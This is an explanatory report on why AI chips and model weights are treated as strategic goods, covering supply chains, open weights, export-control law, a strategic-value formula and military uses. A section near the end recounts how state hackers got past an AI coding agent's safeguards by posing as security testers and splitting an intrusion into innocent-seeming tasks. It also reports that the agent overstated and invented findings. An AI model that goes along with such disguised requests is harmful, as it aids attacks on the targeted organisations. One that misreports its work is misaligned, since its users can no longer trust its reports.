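# Why AI chips and models are treated as strategic goods, and the arguments for and against controlling them

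## What are AI chips, compute and model weights?

AI chips are the processors on which companies train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training; together with the model's design, they are the working model. The US government restricts the sale of advanced chips and has begun to restrict access to particular models. Since 2018 it has tightened its export controls to limit China's access to advanced semiconductors, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered the AI developer Anthropic to obtain licences before it provided its two most advanced models to any foreign person, anywhere in the world. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled the models for everyone, as Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) recount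 in *Sovereign by necessity?*

The strongest case for such restrictions is that advanced AI gives power to whoever holds it, and that this power depends on scarce chips and the weights of the best models. A state that makes either freely available therefore hands power to its rivals. Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, argue along these lines in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They write that great powers have long kept fissile material, chemical weapons and biological agents from terrorists, and can do the same with AI chips and with AI systems that could serve as weapons. Craig Singleton, a China analyst quoted in FDD Action's *Secure Line Readout* (2026), stated the premise as "compute is power". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that powerful AI may be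 the most serious national security threat in a century, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune. When Washington moved to let the chip designer Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China, Amodei compared the sale to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026).

Chips and model weights need to be considered together because published weights reduce the need for chips. Sastry and colleagues explain in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that a person with moderate machine-learning skill can use public weights and skip the huge computation that training requires. They add that nuclear proliferation has no obvious parallel to this. Enriched uranium can't be downloaded as weights can, which weakens the comparison with fissile material.

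Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also ask for less than the short form of the claim suggests. They want to keep "rogue actors" away from chips and from weights that could do catastrophic harm, but would not restrict most models. Amodei has a commercial stake, since Anthropic sells access to its models and competes with firms that give their weights away. Some opponents of controls would sell chips to any buyer and go on publishing weights, because they believe that controls concentrate power and that AI helps defenders more than attackers. *Superintelligence Strategy* summarizes that position but rejects it as neither credible nor coherent as a matter of national security.

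### Training and running a model

A modern AI model is a network of simple processing units arranged in layers. Each connection between units has a numerical strength, called a weight. During training, developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly whenever the output is wrong, to reduce the error. This first stage, called pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science for policymakers. In the second stage, post-training, developers refine the model with narrower sets of examples or with rewards for good answers, which takes less computation but a great deal of human labour. Building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

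Running a trained model, known as inference, also takes chips. Each request sends new numbers through the network, although the weights no longer change. For most of the past decade, models improved mainly because developers made training runs larger. More recently, developers have also improved them by letting a model work longer on each question and write out intermediate steps before it answers. These "reasoning systems" need more computation each time they are used. A country short of chips will therefore struggle to train a strong model, and to serve one to millions of people even if someone else trained it.

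Compute means the computing power available or used to train or run AI models. Analysts measure it in arithmetic operations or, more roughly, in number of chips.

Distillation means training one model, the "student", on the outputs of a more powerful one, the "teacher", so that the student imitates the teacher. It takes far less compute than training a model to the same ability from scratch, and it requires the teacher's outputs but not its weights.

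### What an AI chip does

The core arithmetic of an AI model is multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. A chip can calculate each entry of the answer without waiting for the others, so it can work faster by doing many calculations at once. An ordinary central processor is poorly suited to this because it handles relatively few at a time. A graphics processing unit (GPU), first developed to draw images in games, runs a very large number of simple calculations in parallel.

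In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026), Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues trace how Nvidia turned its graphics hardware into AI hardware. In 2017 the company added tensor cores, small circuits dedicated to matrix arithmetic. A first-generation tensor core could multiply two four-by-four grids of numbers and add a third, performing 64 multiply-and-add steps per tick of the chip's clock. The full operation takes 64 steps because the result has 16 entries and each is a sum of four products. Later generations accept larger grids and numbers stored in fewer bits. A 16-bit number takes up half the memory of a 32-bit one and the chip can process it faster, but it represents values less precisely. A chip's advertised speed is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the bit length of the numbers used, so the US chip rules multiply speed by bit length.

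An AI chip's processor sits idle when data reaches it too slowly, so the chip carries high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips with a very wide connection to the processor. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that from the mid-2000s to 2025 the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's best data-centre chips doubled about every 1.4 years, while the capacity and bandwidth of their memory took well over three years to double. This gap has made memory more valuable, and it is now the largest component cost of an AI chip.

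### Who makes the chips

No country makes an advanced AI chip alone. The first stage, design, is mostly American. Nvidia and AMD design chips for sale, and Google and Amazon design their own. MacroPolo's *AI Chips Supply Chain Map* puts the United States' share of the market at this stage, including design software, at 85 per cent and China's at 5 per cent.

The designers own no factories for these chips, so they send their designs to the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes about 90 per cent of the world's advanced chips by MacroPolo's count. TSMC uses light to print circuits onto discs of silicon. For the finest patterns it needs extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only ASML in the Netherlands supplies. TSMC is building up production in Arizona, but the hardware news site Wccftech reported that virtually all output on the process used for Nvidia's Blackwell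 chips was in Taiwan.

SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make the high-bandwidth memory. In a step called advanced packaging, TSMC then mounts the memory and processor side by side on a thin layer of silicon, which connects them with far denser wiring than conventional packaging allows. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC fabricates the processor roughly 16 weeks before the finished chip ships.

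The main bottleneck in AI chip production changes from year to year. *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates how much of the world's supply of chip components Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon use. Packaging was the scarcest in late 2024 and early 2025, when the four companies used nearly all of TSMC's packaging capacity. As TSMC expanded, the shortage moved to memory, where Epoch AI expects it to last through 2027. Memory rose from about half of the four companies' component spending in early 2024 to roughly two-thirds by late 2025. The processors themselves were easier to get, because the four companies used only about 11 per cent of leading-edge capacity and could outbid phone and computer makers for more. The scarcity that chip controls rely on has therefore shifted from TSMC in Taiwan towards memory makers, which are mostly South Korean.

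Finished chips go into data centres, which supply the electricity, cooling and fast connections that let thousands of chips work on one job. Some AI developers train models on their own machines, and others rent computing power from cloud companies. The United States and China together control about 90 per cent of the computing power behind frontier systems (the most capable models of the day), according to Woodward and Rogoyski.

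The credit insurer Atradius warns that such concentration leaves the supply of AI hardware exposed to tariffs, export controls and transport disruptions. It also limits what the US government can do alone, because American firms dominate design, but the only maker of the key machines is Dutch and the dominant factory is Taiwanese. The speakers at FDD Action's briefing named alignment with allies as one of the gaps in the current controls.

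### Open weights and open source

A closed model's weights stay with the developer. Customers use the model over the internet, through an app or an interface that lets their own software send it requests. The developer can watch how people use the model, refuse some requests and cut off an account. A thief could still copy the weights, because they are stored as a file, though the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no publicly confirmed theft up to December 2025.

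An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Users can run it on their own machines without sending their data elsewhere, and can retrain it for a minority language or for medical notes. They can also remove its safeguards without the developer's knowledge.

People often call such models "open source", usually incorrectly. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition for software, published a separate one for AI. Under that definition, anyone must be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. The developer must supply the weights, the complete code for training and running the model, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The definition does not require the data themselves where a developer cannot share them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses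 a stricter category, "fully open", for models whose training data outsiders can also download, with no restrictions on use.

Few well-known models pass either test. *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), a report by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, compared sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the data recipe that the definition requires. Meta's Llama models carry a restrictive licence and lack training code. Exceptions include a national model that a public consortium in Switzerland trained on public supercomputers and released with its weights, data and training code. A person who has only the weights can use and alter a model but cannot rebuild it or check what went into it.

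Running an open-weight model still requires chips. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At 16 bits (two bytes) each, they would fill 5.6 terabytes. An Nvidia H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so it would take 40 of them to hold the model, and answering questions would require additional memory. Storing each parameter in four bits would reduce the number of chips needed to hold the model to ten. In their *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) conclude that the risk of misuse comes mainly from well-resourced actors, because the largest open-weight models take substantial compute and expertise to run and retrain.

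As of December 2026, the strongest publicly available models are closed and American, and the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared them on an index that combines many tests. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with 337, a score that a closed model had reached about three months earlier, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, scored 323. Laboratories may have stronger models that they have not released. American companies such as Meta pioneered open weights, but Chinese companies now lead. This complicates the argument that weights are too powerful to circulate, because China is the target of American chip controls and no American rule can stop a Chinese company from publishing its weights.

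### How an export control works

An export control forbids the transfer of certain items to certain places or recipients without a government licence. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs the controls on goods that have both civilian and military uses. The law also treats it as an export when a company in California releases controlled technology to a foreign national in the same building.

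BIS keeps a list of controlled items. It sets a technical threshold for many of them, such as a level of computing speed, because a rule that only named products would not cover new ones. A seller whose item is above the threshold must apply for a licence, which BIS may grant, refuse or issue with conditions, often depending on the destination. In January 2025 BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted the world into three tiers for advanced chips and certain model weights. Buyers in the two more favoured tiers would have needed no licence or could have expected approval, as the law firm Miller & Chevalier explains. Four months later, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. Licences can also be bargained over. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 chip to China in exchange for a payment to the US government, according to the Congressional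 Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026).

A company that ships without a licence risks a fine and, if it knowingly broke the rules, prosecution. To deter violations, the threat has to outweigh the profit from the sale. The speakers at FDD Action's briefing doubted that it does, saying that civil penalties often amount to a business expense.

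All of this assumes that an exporter holds the item and can withhold it. Nvidia can decline to ship a chip, and the developer of a closed model can decline to serve a customer. The developer of an open-weight model loses that control on the day it releases the weights. Websites that host the model can take copies down, which deters casual users, but anyone who has already saved the file can keep it and pass it on. Tse and colleagues point out that a developer can release a closed model's weights later but cannot undo a release.

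## What makes a good strategic, and do AI chips and models qualify?

Since the late 1940s, officials and scholars have argued about which goods matter enough for governments to control their export, usually as a dispute over the word "strategic". In a 1958 textbook, the economist Thomas Schelling wrote that a good is strategic only if a country can fight with it or turn it into something to fight with. In 1985 the political scientist David Baldwin complained that widespread misunderstanding of the term was among the biggest obstacles to intelligent debate about economic statecraft, the use of trade and finance in foreign policy. Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, quote both men and argue that a good is strategic when it has important effects that favour one nation over its rivals, and when companies and military services will not deal with those effects on their own.

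### The test of military use

US officials used a test much like Schelling's. The Foreign Operations Administration's *East-West Trade Trends*, a 1954 report to Congress on controls against the Soviet bloc, defines strategic goods as those that would contribute significantly to the bloc's warmaking power. A jet plane clearly qualified and a suit of clothing clearly didn't, but bicycles and typewriters were harder to place because they strengthen an economy, and a stronger economy can support a stronger army. On that reasoning, some people held that every good was strategic. According to Dobson's study of the Truman administration's policy, the US Commerce Department effectively took that position during the Korean War and advocated a complete embargo.

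The Foreign Operations Administration rejected this view for peacetime because Western countries also gained from the trade. It treated "strategicness" as a matter of degree and offered no rigid definition. The same item could be more or less strategic depending on its destination and on supplies behind the Iron Curtain.

By the 1980s the military test also looked too narrow. After the Polish government imposed martial law in December 1981, President Reagan restricted exports of equipment for a gas pipeline from Siberia to Western Europe. Dresser France, the subsidiary of a Texan company, had a contract to supply 21 compressors, and the French government told it to go ahead. Washington halted the subsidiary's work by ordering the parent company to cut off the technical data it sent to France by telephone and satellite. Kierzkowski (1988), in *Strategic Trade, Embargoes, and Imperfect Competition*,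 concluded that the concept had to extend far beyond military uses to services for which the buyer has no substitute. A closed AI model can be such a service, since the developer supplies it continuously over the internet and can stop at any time.

### Ding and Dafoe's formula

Ding and Dafoe express their theory as a product of three factors:

Strategic level = importance × externality × nationalization

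A good's importance is its usefulness to an economy or a military. Freight transport, for example, is more important than high fashion because it contributes more to growth.

An externality is a harm or benefit to people outside a transaction. A company that researches a foundational technology pays the whole cost, but other companies get part of the benefit, so it does less research than would be best for the country. The same thing happens inside a government when the navy would have to pay for something that also helps the air force. Ding and Dafoe give this factor the most attention because it explains why national leaders need to step in. Where the externality is small, companies or military services already supply enough.

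Nationalization here means how much of the externality goes to one nation and not to its rivals, rather than state ownership. For example, an advance in fundamental medical research may be very useful, but it spreads easily to other countries, so it gives none of them much advantage over the others.

The factors are multiplied because a good needs all three to be strategic, so if one is zero, the product is zero. The M240 machine gun is essential equipment for infantry platoons, but most nations can easily build or buy one, so leaders have no externality to correct. The gun would be strategic under Schelling's test but not under Ding and Dafoe's. A new brewing technique could give its inventor a lasting lead, but it fails on importance because the brewing industry is too small to affect national power. ITER, a 35-nation project to demonstrate nuclear fusion, is important and very hard for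 anyone else to replicate, but it fails on nationalization because its gains will spread across countries.

Each factor is a matter of degree, and a good's strategic level can change as technology spreads or as a country changes its strategy. Ding and Dafoe give no units or method of measurement. Two analysts using the formula can therefore still disagree, though they can see which factor they disagree about.

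### Cumulative, infrastructure and dependency logics

The externalities that make goods strategic take three main forms, which Ding and Dafoe call strategic logics.

The cumulative logic applies where advantages build up with time, scale or experience, so that latecomers struggle to enter. Aircraft engines since 1945 are the standard example. Research is expensive and the skills take years to learn, and China's defence companies still lagged behind the leading makers despite government support. In stealth aircraft, much of the knowledge lies in the collective experience of the organisations that build them, so a rival can't acquire it by stealing blueprints or even kidnapping engineers.

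The infrastructure logic applies to goods that benefit a whole economy or military. Between 1850 and 1890, American railways helped workers to move, factories to produce on a larger scale and wholesalers to distribute food, and the railway companies could not charge for all of these benefits. Radar similarly strengthened air defence, but only in countries whose armed services shared it. Germany had the more advanced sets early on, but its navy told the air force nothing about them. When British bombers attacked two days after Britain declared war, German radar detected them but no fighters went up to intercept. Britain had meanwhile built its radar into a working air defence system.

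The dependency logic applies to essential goods that have few suppliers and few substitutes, and that an adversary could cut off. Germany needed nitrates for explosives in the First World War, and Chile produced almost 80 per cent of the world's supply. The British blockade stopped Germany's imports. An individual importer suffers only part of the harm from a national shortage, so it does too little to prevent one.

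Germany kept fighting partly because it had developed synthetic nitrogen, and such substitutes have often spoiled plans for economic warfare. A VoxEU column explains the economist Mançur Olson's argument that countries need what a good does for them rather than the good itself. In 1943 American bombers largely destroyed the factories around Schweinfurt that held about half of Germany's ball-bearing capacity, with almost no effect on war production. Many machines could run on plain bearings, so Germany saved its remaining ball bearings for the machines that needed them while it rebuilt capacity elsewhere. Olson also recognised that substitution has limits. By late 1944 Germany relied on synthetic oil, itself a substitute, and had nothing to replace it with when bombers hit the plants.

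Import figures alone are therefore a poor measure of dependency. *Blockading Britain and Germany during World War I* (Broadberry and Harrison, 2026) shows that Britain entered the war producing 35 per cent of its food and Germany 80 per cent, yet Germany ran short while Britain fed itself adequately. Likewise, a country that loses access to the best AI chips can move the chips it has to its most important uses and run other work on slower ones. Losing access still harms it, but perhaps much less than the share of chips it used to import would suggest.

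Some goods fit all three logics. Ding and Dafoe give oil as the prototype and chips as another example. Few companies have the money and experience to make advanced chips. Better chips improve computers, machine tools and robots across the economy. The same small group of factories supplies both weapons makers and civilian industry.

Chips clearly involve externalities, but economists have found that these are less confined to one country than the word "strategic" suggests. Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, studied seven generations of memory chips between 1974 and 1992. They estimated that learning cut unit costs by an average of 20 per cent each time cumulative output doubled. A company learned three times as much from making one more chip itself as it did when another company made one. Learning spread between companies in different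 countries as readily as between companies in the same country, so a government that subsidised its own chipmakers also helped their foreign competitors.

*Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues, 2024) used data for 2004 to 2019 and found a similar learning rate, about 22 per cent. It also found strong learning across borders, but Goldberg and colleagues stress that companies share knowledge deliberately, through foreign investment, licensing and joint research, and can refuse to do so. Outside the United States, they found no domestic chip industry that had grown up without substantial foreign technology. Nationalization is therefore partly a result of policy, since an export control can raise it by blocking transfers that companies would otherwise have made.

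### Scoring chips, machines and models

The table applies the formula to five items from the perspective of a US planner who sees China as the rival and counts allies' gains as American ones. The scores, from 0 to 1, are illustrative guesses and do not come from Ding and Dafoe.

| Item | Importance | Externality | Nationalization | Strategic level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading AI chip | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.50 |
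| Extreme ultraviolet lithography machine | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.65 |
| Closed model's weights | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.32 |
| Open-weight model (the same weights, published) | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Published algorithm | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.07 |

The AI chip scores high on importance because models can't run without it. *Blocking China's Access to AI Chips Matters to U.S. National Security*, a 2023 essay from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, quotes a 2018 report from Tsinghua University in Beijing: "No chip, no AI." The externality is large because a company that sells chips to a rival state's laboratories receives the revenue but bears almost none of the harm to national security. Nationalization is fairly high because a chip is a physical object that its holder can use and others can't copy. Nationalization is still below 1 because a rival can make weaker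 chips or use chips located in other countries.

The lithography machine scores slightly higher because ASML has no competitor. Its nationalization score depends on Dutch cooperation, so a planner who counted only American gains would have to lower it.

A closed model's weights are as important as the model itself. If a foreign state stole the weights, the developer would suffer only part of the damage, and because of this externality it may spend too little on protecting them. Nationalization, the extent to which the advantage stays within one country, is moderate because competitors can distil the model and the best Chinese open-weight models are only months behind.

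Publishing a model's weights lowers its nationalization score. The open-weight model in the table has the same weights as the closed one and is just as useful, but a rival can download it, so nationalization falls from 0.6 to 0.1 and the strategic level falls to a sixth of what it was. The nationalization score stays above zero because a large model still needs many chips, so a country with more chips gains more from the same weights. Publication probably also raises the externality, since anyone can build on the weights without paying, but even an externality of 1 would bring the strategic level only to 0.09.

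A published algorithm scores low for the same reason. Ding and Dafoe, whose own table uses only ones and zeros, give publications in basic science a one for importance, a one for externality and a zero for nationalization. Adding the factors instead of multiplying them would hide how low the algorithm scores. It would total 1.8 against 2.1 for the closed weights, although their products differ more than fourfold.

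Some of these results could easily change. If the chip's nationalization factor were 0.9, the chip would tie with the lithography machine. The gap between published and unpublished items is much more robust, because it would remain under any plausible change to the other two factors.

A published model can have a low strategic level and still be dangerous. The formula measures advantage over a rival, but a model that helped terrorists build a weapon could harm every country at once. Ding and Dafoe score the ozone layer similarly, as important and full of externalities but not a source of advantage for one nation. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want to keep dangerous weights from "rogue actors". This argument is separate from the one about national power, and it could justify withholding a model that scores close to zero on the formula.

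### The lists of the 1980s

Ding and Dafoe use the rivalry between the United States and Japan to show how judgements of this kind go wrong. As Japanese companies caught up in the 1980s, US agencies, academics and industry groups produced dozens of lists of critical technologies. The National Critical Technologies Panel, which the government relied on from 1990 to identify critical technologies, gave no criteria and left the choice to 13 people from government and industry. Most of the lists ranked technologies by importance without establishing whether companies would neglect them unless the state stepped in.

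Some goods have been called strategic without deserving it. In 1986 the Commerce Department reported a trade deficit in high-tech industries, and several new councils and commissions followed. The figures covered whole industries, so they included scales and cash registers, which counted as office machines. Counting only high-tech products turns the $17 billion deficit for 1985 to 1988 into a $3.5 billion surplus.

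The US made a worse mistake with machine tools. In 1986 the government negotiated five-year limits on imports from Japan and other countries, mainly because the defence industry needed the tools. But many machine tools were standard products that no single country dominated, and new suppliers were emerging in Belgium, Denmark, Italy and Spain. The limits held these suppliers back, which undermined the aim of depending less on Japan. The real dependence was on narrower products, such as grinders for ceramics.

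Officials also neglected goods that did deserve attention. In November 1988 a clothing company called Avtex announced that foreign competition was forcing it to close. It turned out to be the only producer of a rayon fibre that missile and rocket makers needed, and existing stocks would have run out before anyone could approve a replacement. The government and the aerospace industry negotiated a deal to keep the company open. The Pentagon knew that software was important, but its weapons systems used about 400 programming languages and variants. It created a common language, Ada, but the office in charge of spreading it never had a budget of more than $7 million. The air force sent nobody when officials called contractors together to agree on standards.

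Policymakers protected supercomputers more actively than steel, although the steel market was far larger. Ding and Dafoe think policymakers got this case right, because experience with one generation of supercomputers carried over to the next, while steelmaking had become standard technology that any country could adopt.

The case illustrates the theory but does not prove it. Ding and Dafoe judged the old lists with hindsight, and they acknowledge that other causes mattered. Japan's economic troubles later weakened its machine-tool industry and removed the American vulnerability anyway. Their criticism of broad categories is still persuasive, and it is relevant to how governments design AI controls. Treating every AI model as strategic would repeat the error made with machine tools, while a rule that covers only the fastest chips avoids it.

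The incentives that inflated the old lists still exist. *Critical Conditions* (Bromley, Freymann and Suzuki, 2026) warns that companies seeking subsidies or protection exaggerate how critical their products are, while foreign firms that want to keep selling understate it. It says governments should presume that most dependencies are of low or medium importance and reserve the highest rating for a few. Nvidia and Anthropic both have money at stake in how Washington classifies chips and models, so their statements deserve the same suspicion.

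### Does "strategic" mean "restrict"?

Ding and Dafoe conclude that all three logics apply to AI and that the infrastructure logic matters most. They see AI as a general-purpose technology, like electricity, that can transform many industries but needs complementary inventions and changes in how organisations work. On this view, a country gains most when its companies and armed forces use AI well. Writing in 2021, they thought policymakers focused too much on the dependency logic, and therefore on denying China hardware. They also expected a military lead to be hard to keep in applications that build directly on open civilian research.

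Their theory does not imply that governments should restrict every strategic good. They warn against moving straight from identifying a strategic good to adopting a policy for it, because governments can waste money, reward lobbyists and back the wrong technology. The right policy also depends on which logic makes the good strategic. A good with cumulative advantages calls for investment and large sales, so that producers gain experience. An infrastructure good calls for wide adoption, common standards and public research. A country that depends on foreign suppliers can stockpile, find substitutes or help new producers start up. Withholding a good makes most sense for a supplier country whose rival depends on that good.

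These remedies can conflict. American companies held about half the world market for chipmaking equipment when Ding and Dafoe wrote. Refusing to sell to China would exploit Chinese dependence, but American companies would lose revenue and experience that Japanese and European competitors could gain. Allied controls can reduce this problem, although every country that takes part still gives up Chinese customers. The Dutch and Japanese governments announced their own restrictions in March 2023, and their countries and the United States together account for nearly 90 per cent of sales, according to CSIS.

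In the CSIS essay, Gregory Allen answers that continued sales would not have kept China dependent. By 2015, years before the main American controls, the Chinese government had already set out to replace foreign chips, so it would have bought American chips only until it could make its own. This weakens the case for selling chips to keep China dependent. But controls still lose revenue for the seller, and a buyer that already wants to replace its supplier has more reason to hurry once it is cut off. Bromley and colleagues give the example of rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics. After China restricted exports to Japan in 2010, Japanese companies and agencies built other supply chains and developed substitutes within several years.

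Governments have responded to the strategic importance of chips mostly by spending money. Goldberg and colleagues found that subsidies, including grants, tax incentives, loans and purchases of shares, were the main form of state support. China was a prominent user of subsidies but not an outlier for the size of its market. CSIS's *Economic Warfare and Military Power* describes how the US government is also trying to turn defence contracts into assets that companies can borrow against. Washington supports its chip industry at home and also restricts sales abroad. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that a rule of November 2026 requires licences for AI chip sales to five more countries.

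For open-weight models, the US government has drawn almost the opposite conclusion from the same premise. Its *2025 AI Action Plan* states that such models have "geostrategic value" because they could become global standards in parts of business and research, so the government wants leading American ones in circulation. This extends the infrastructure logic. Rivals can also benefit from a published model, but if companies abroad build their products around it, its country of origin may gain influence over standards and attract customers for related services. The nationalization score of 0.1 in the table may be too low for a model that succeeds in this way, whether it is American or Chinese.

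The policy is not settled. In August 2026 the White House listed 15 technologies as critical to national security but left out open-weight AI (Stan 2026, *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*). On chips, officials face a choice between bargaining with China and strictly enforcing the controls, according to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026).

The case for restricting a strategic good needs three further premises: the rival lacks a good substitute, the rival would lose more than the restricting country, and the holder can withhold the good. Advanced AI chips plausibly meet all three conditions, although the size of the losses on each side is disputed. The case is weaker for closed weights, because a rival that can't get the best American model can use a Chinese one instead. Published weights can't be withheld, so they fail the third condition. *How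 Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of these models, but only if applied at the right chokepoints.

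## What advantages in defence, autonomy and manufacturing are the controls meant to protect?

The US government has defended its chip controls mainly on military grounds. In its first broad rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (October 2022), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote that China was using AI and supercomputers to improve the "speed and accuracy of its military decision making, planning, and logistics". It also cited autonomous systems for radar and jamming, the design of nuclear and hypersonic weapons, and the surveillance of Chinese citizens. When it tightened the rule a year later, BIS (2023) added that AI models trained on advanced chips could improve the design and use of such weapons.

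The official reasoning has since widened from weapons to national power in general. In its March 2026 annual threat assessment, the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) wrote that global leadership in AI gives the United States "first-mover advantage", and that progress elsewhere was "challenging U.S. economic competitiveness and national security advantages". It named China as the most capable competitor and said Beijing aims to take the lead by 2030.

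These statements contain four arguments, about defence, autonomous machines, manufacturing and a lead that grows by itself. A control on data-centre chips protects an advantage only if the advantage depends on having many such chips, and the four advantages differ widely in how much they do.

### Intelligence, targeting and command

The defence argument has three premises. Armed forces gain from processing information faster than their enemies. AI does a growing share of that processing, and does it better with stronger models and more chips. The Chinese military would use American chips for this work if it could get them. If all three are true, a company that sells AI chips to China strengthens a military that American forces may have to fight.

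There is good evidence for the first two premises. According to the U.S. Intelligence Community, AI has already influenced targeting and sped up decisions in recent conflicts, and it lets analysts make sense of datasets too large for people to read. *From Data to Victory* (Grossman and Goldman, 2026) describes AI as spreading widely into military and intelligence work. This work requires specialized hardware. When the Pentagon started Project Maven, its first large AI effort, in 2017, the department's existing computers were completely unsuited to modern AI, according to CSIS, so Maven had to build its own infrastructure with AI chips. The project's budget eventually passed $250 million a year, and a significant share went on computing.

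The third premise rests on Chinese procurement records. Researchers at Georgetown University reviewed 21,088 Chinese military contracts from April to November 2020 and found that every purchase of AI chips specified an American product. The Wall Street Journal later found that China's top nuclear weapons research institute had repeatedly bought American GPUs. BIS was already worried about this in 2015, when it restricted exports to four Chinese organisations over supercomputers it believed were helping nuclear weapons work.

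The contracts show what the Chinese military wanted before the 2022 controls, not what it uses now. The figure of 21,088 counts every contract the researchers read, and most of them may not have involved chips. But the contracts explain why the controls apply to the whole country. Earlier rules barred sales only to military users. American companies obeyed them, according to CSIS, but resellers inside China passed the chips to the military.

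Even if all of this is true, the controls may not deprive the Chinese military of much. A government short of chips can supply its armed forces first and leave civilian users to bear most of the shortage. How much the military loses depends on how many chips it needs, and there is no good public estimate of that number.

Better technology also doesn't guarantee better fighting. Modern War Journal's *Innovation and Autonomy in the Future Fight* (2026) warns that "technology absent doctrine creates vulnerability". For example, Germany had radar in 1939, but its navy kept it from the air force.

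### The espionage campaign of 2025

The best-documented case of a state using AI against its rivals is a cyber operation. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to break into computer networks. A coding agent is a model that can run commands and use software tools as well as write text. Anthropic linked the group to the Chinese state and labelled it GTG-1002. The group targeted about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies (Anthropic, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, 2025).

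The attackers got past the model's safeguards by posing as employees of cybersecurity firms testing a client's defences, and by dividing the attack into small tasks that each looked legitimate on their own. Claude then mapped the target's network, looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by its value as intelligence. The human operators chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to attack. In one example, the AI spent between one and four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while a human spent between two and ten minutes on the task. Anthropic estimates that the AI carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work.

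Only a handful of the intrusions succeeded. Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up. It reported passwords that didn't work, and it presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The operators therefore had to check its results, which used up some of the time they had saved.

The campaign is strong evidence that AI helps state hackers, but it gives little support to chip controls. The attackers used an American model over the internet and needed no advanced chips of their own. Anthropic, the model's developer, stopped them because it could monitor its customers and close their accounts, which it did over the following ten days. This supports monitoring access to closed models. Almost everything publicly known about the operation comes from Anthropic, which could see only the use of its own model.

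Woodward and Rogoyski also note that the campaigns observed so far exploited familiar weaknesses, such as default passwords and outdated software. GTG-1002 relied mostly on open-source hacking tools. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said in March 2026 that AI attacks tended to be fairly easy to detect. On this evidence, a government could protect its networks more cheaply by fixing such weaknesses than by keeping AI from its rivals.

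That objection was stronger in 2025 than it is now. The same British centre reported rapid improvement on a lifelike simulation of an attack. At first the best public models barely got started, but a year and a half later they could get through more than half of it for about £65 per attempt, though none finished it. By July 2026 the strongest closed models, with their safeguards switched off, could complete a 32-step intrusion into a simulated company network in six or seven attempts out of ten, while the open-weight Kimi K3 managed one in ten. The simulated network was weakly defended, but Anthropic has also reported that its Mythos Preview model found critical flaws in every major operating system and browser, and basic security practices don't protect against flaws that nobody knew about.

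AI helps defenders too. Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, told the Senate in March 2026 that attackers and defenders would both use it to work faster. Criminals would be a danger even if no state gained an advantage over another. Gabbard (2026) also described an extortion scheme of August 2025 in which attackers used an AI tool against governments, hospitals, emergency services and religious institutions.

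### Code-breaking

A state that can break its rivals' encryption can read their messages, and in 2026 AI began to do original work in this field. In July Anthropic published an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme. Such schemes let a computer check that a message or website comes from its stated source. HAWK had survived two years of expert review as a candidate for a US standard meant to withstand quantum computers, which could break most signature schemes now in use. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), the AI model Mythos Preview, working with one researcher who was not a specialist in the field, found the attack in about 60 hours at a cost of roughly $100,000.

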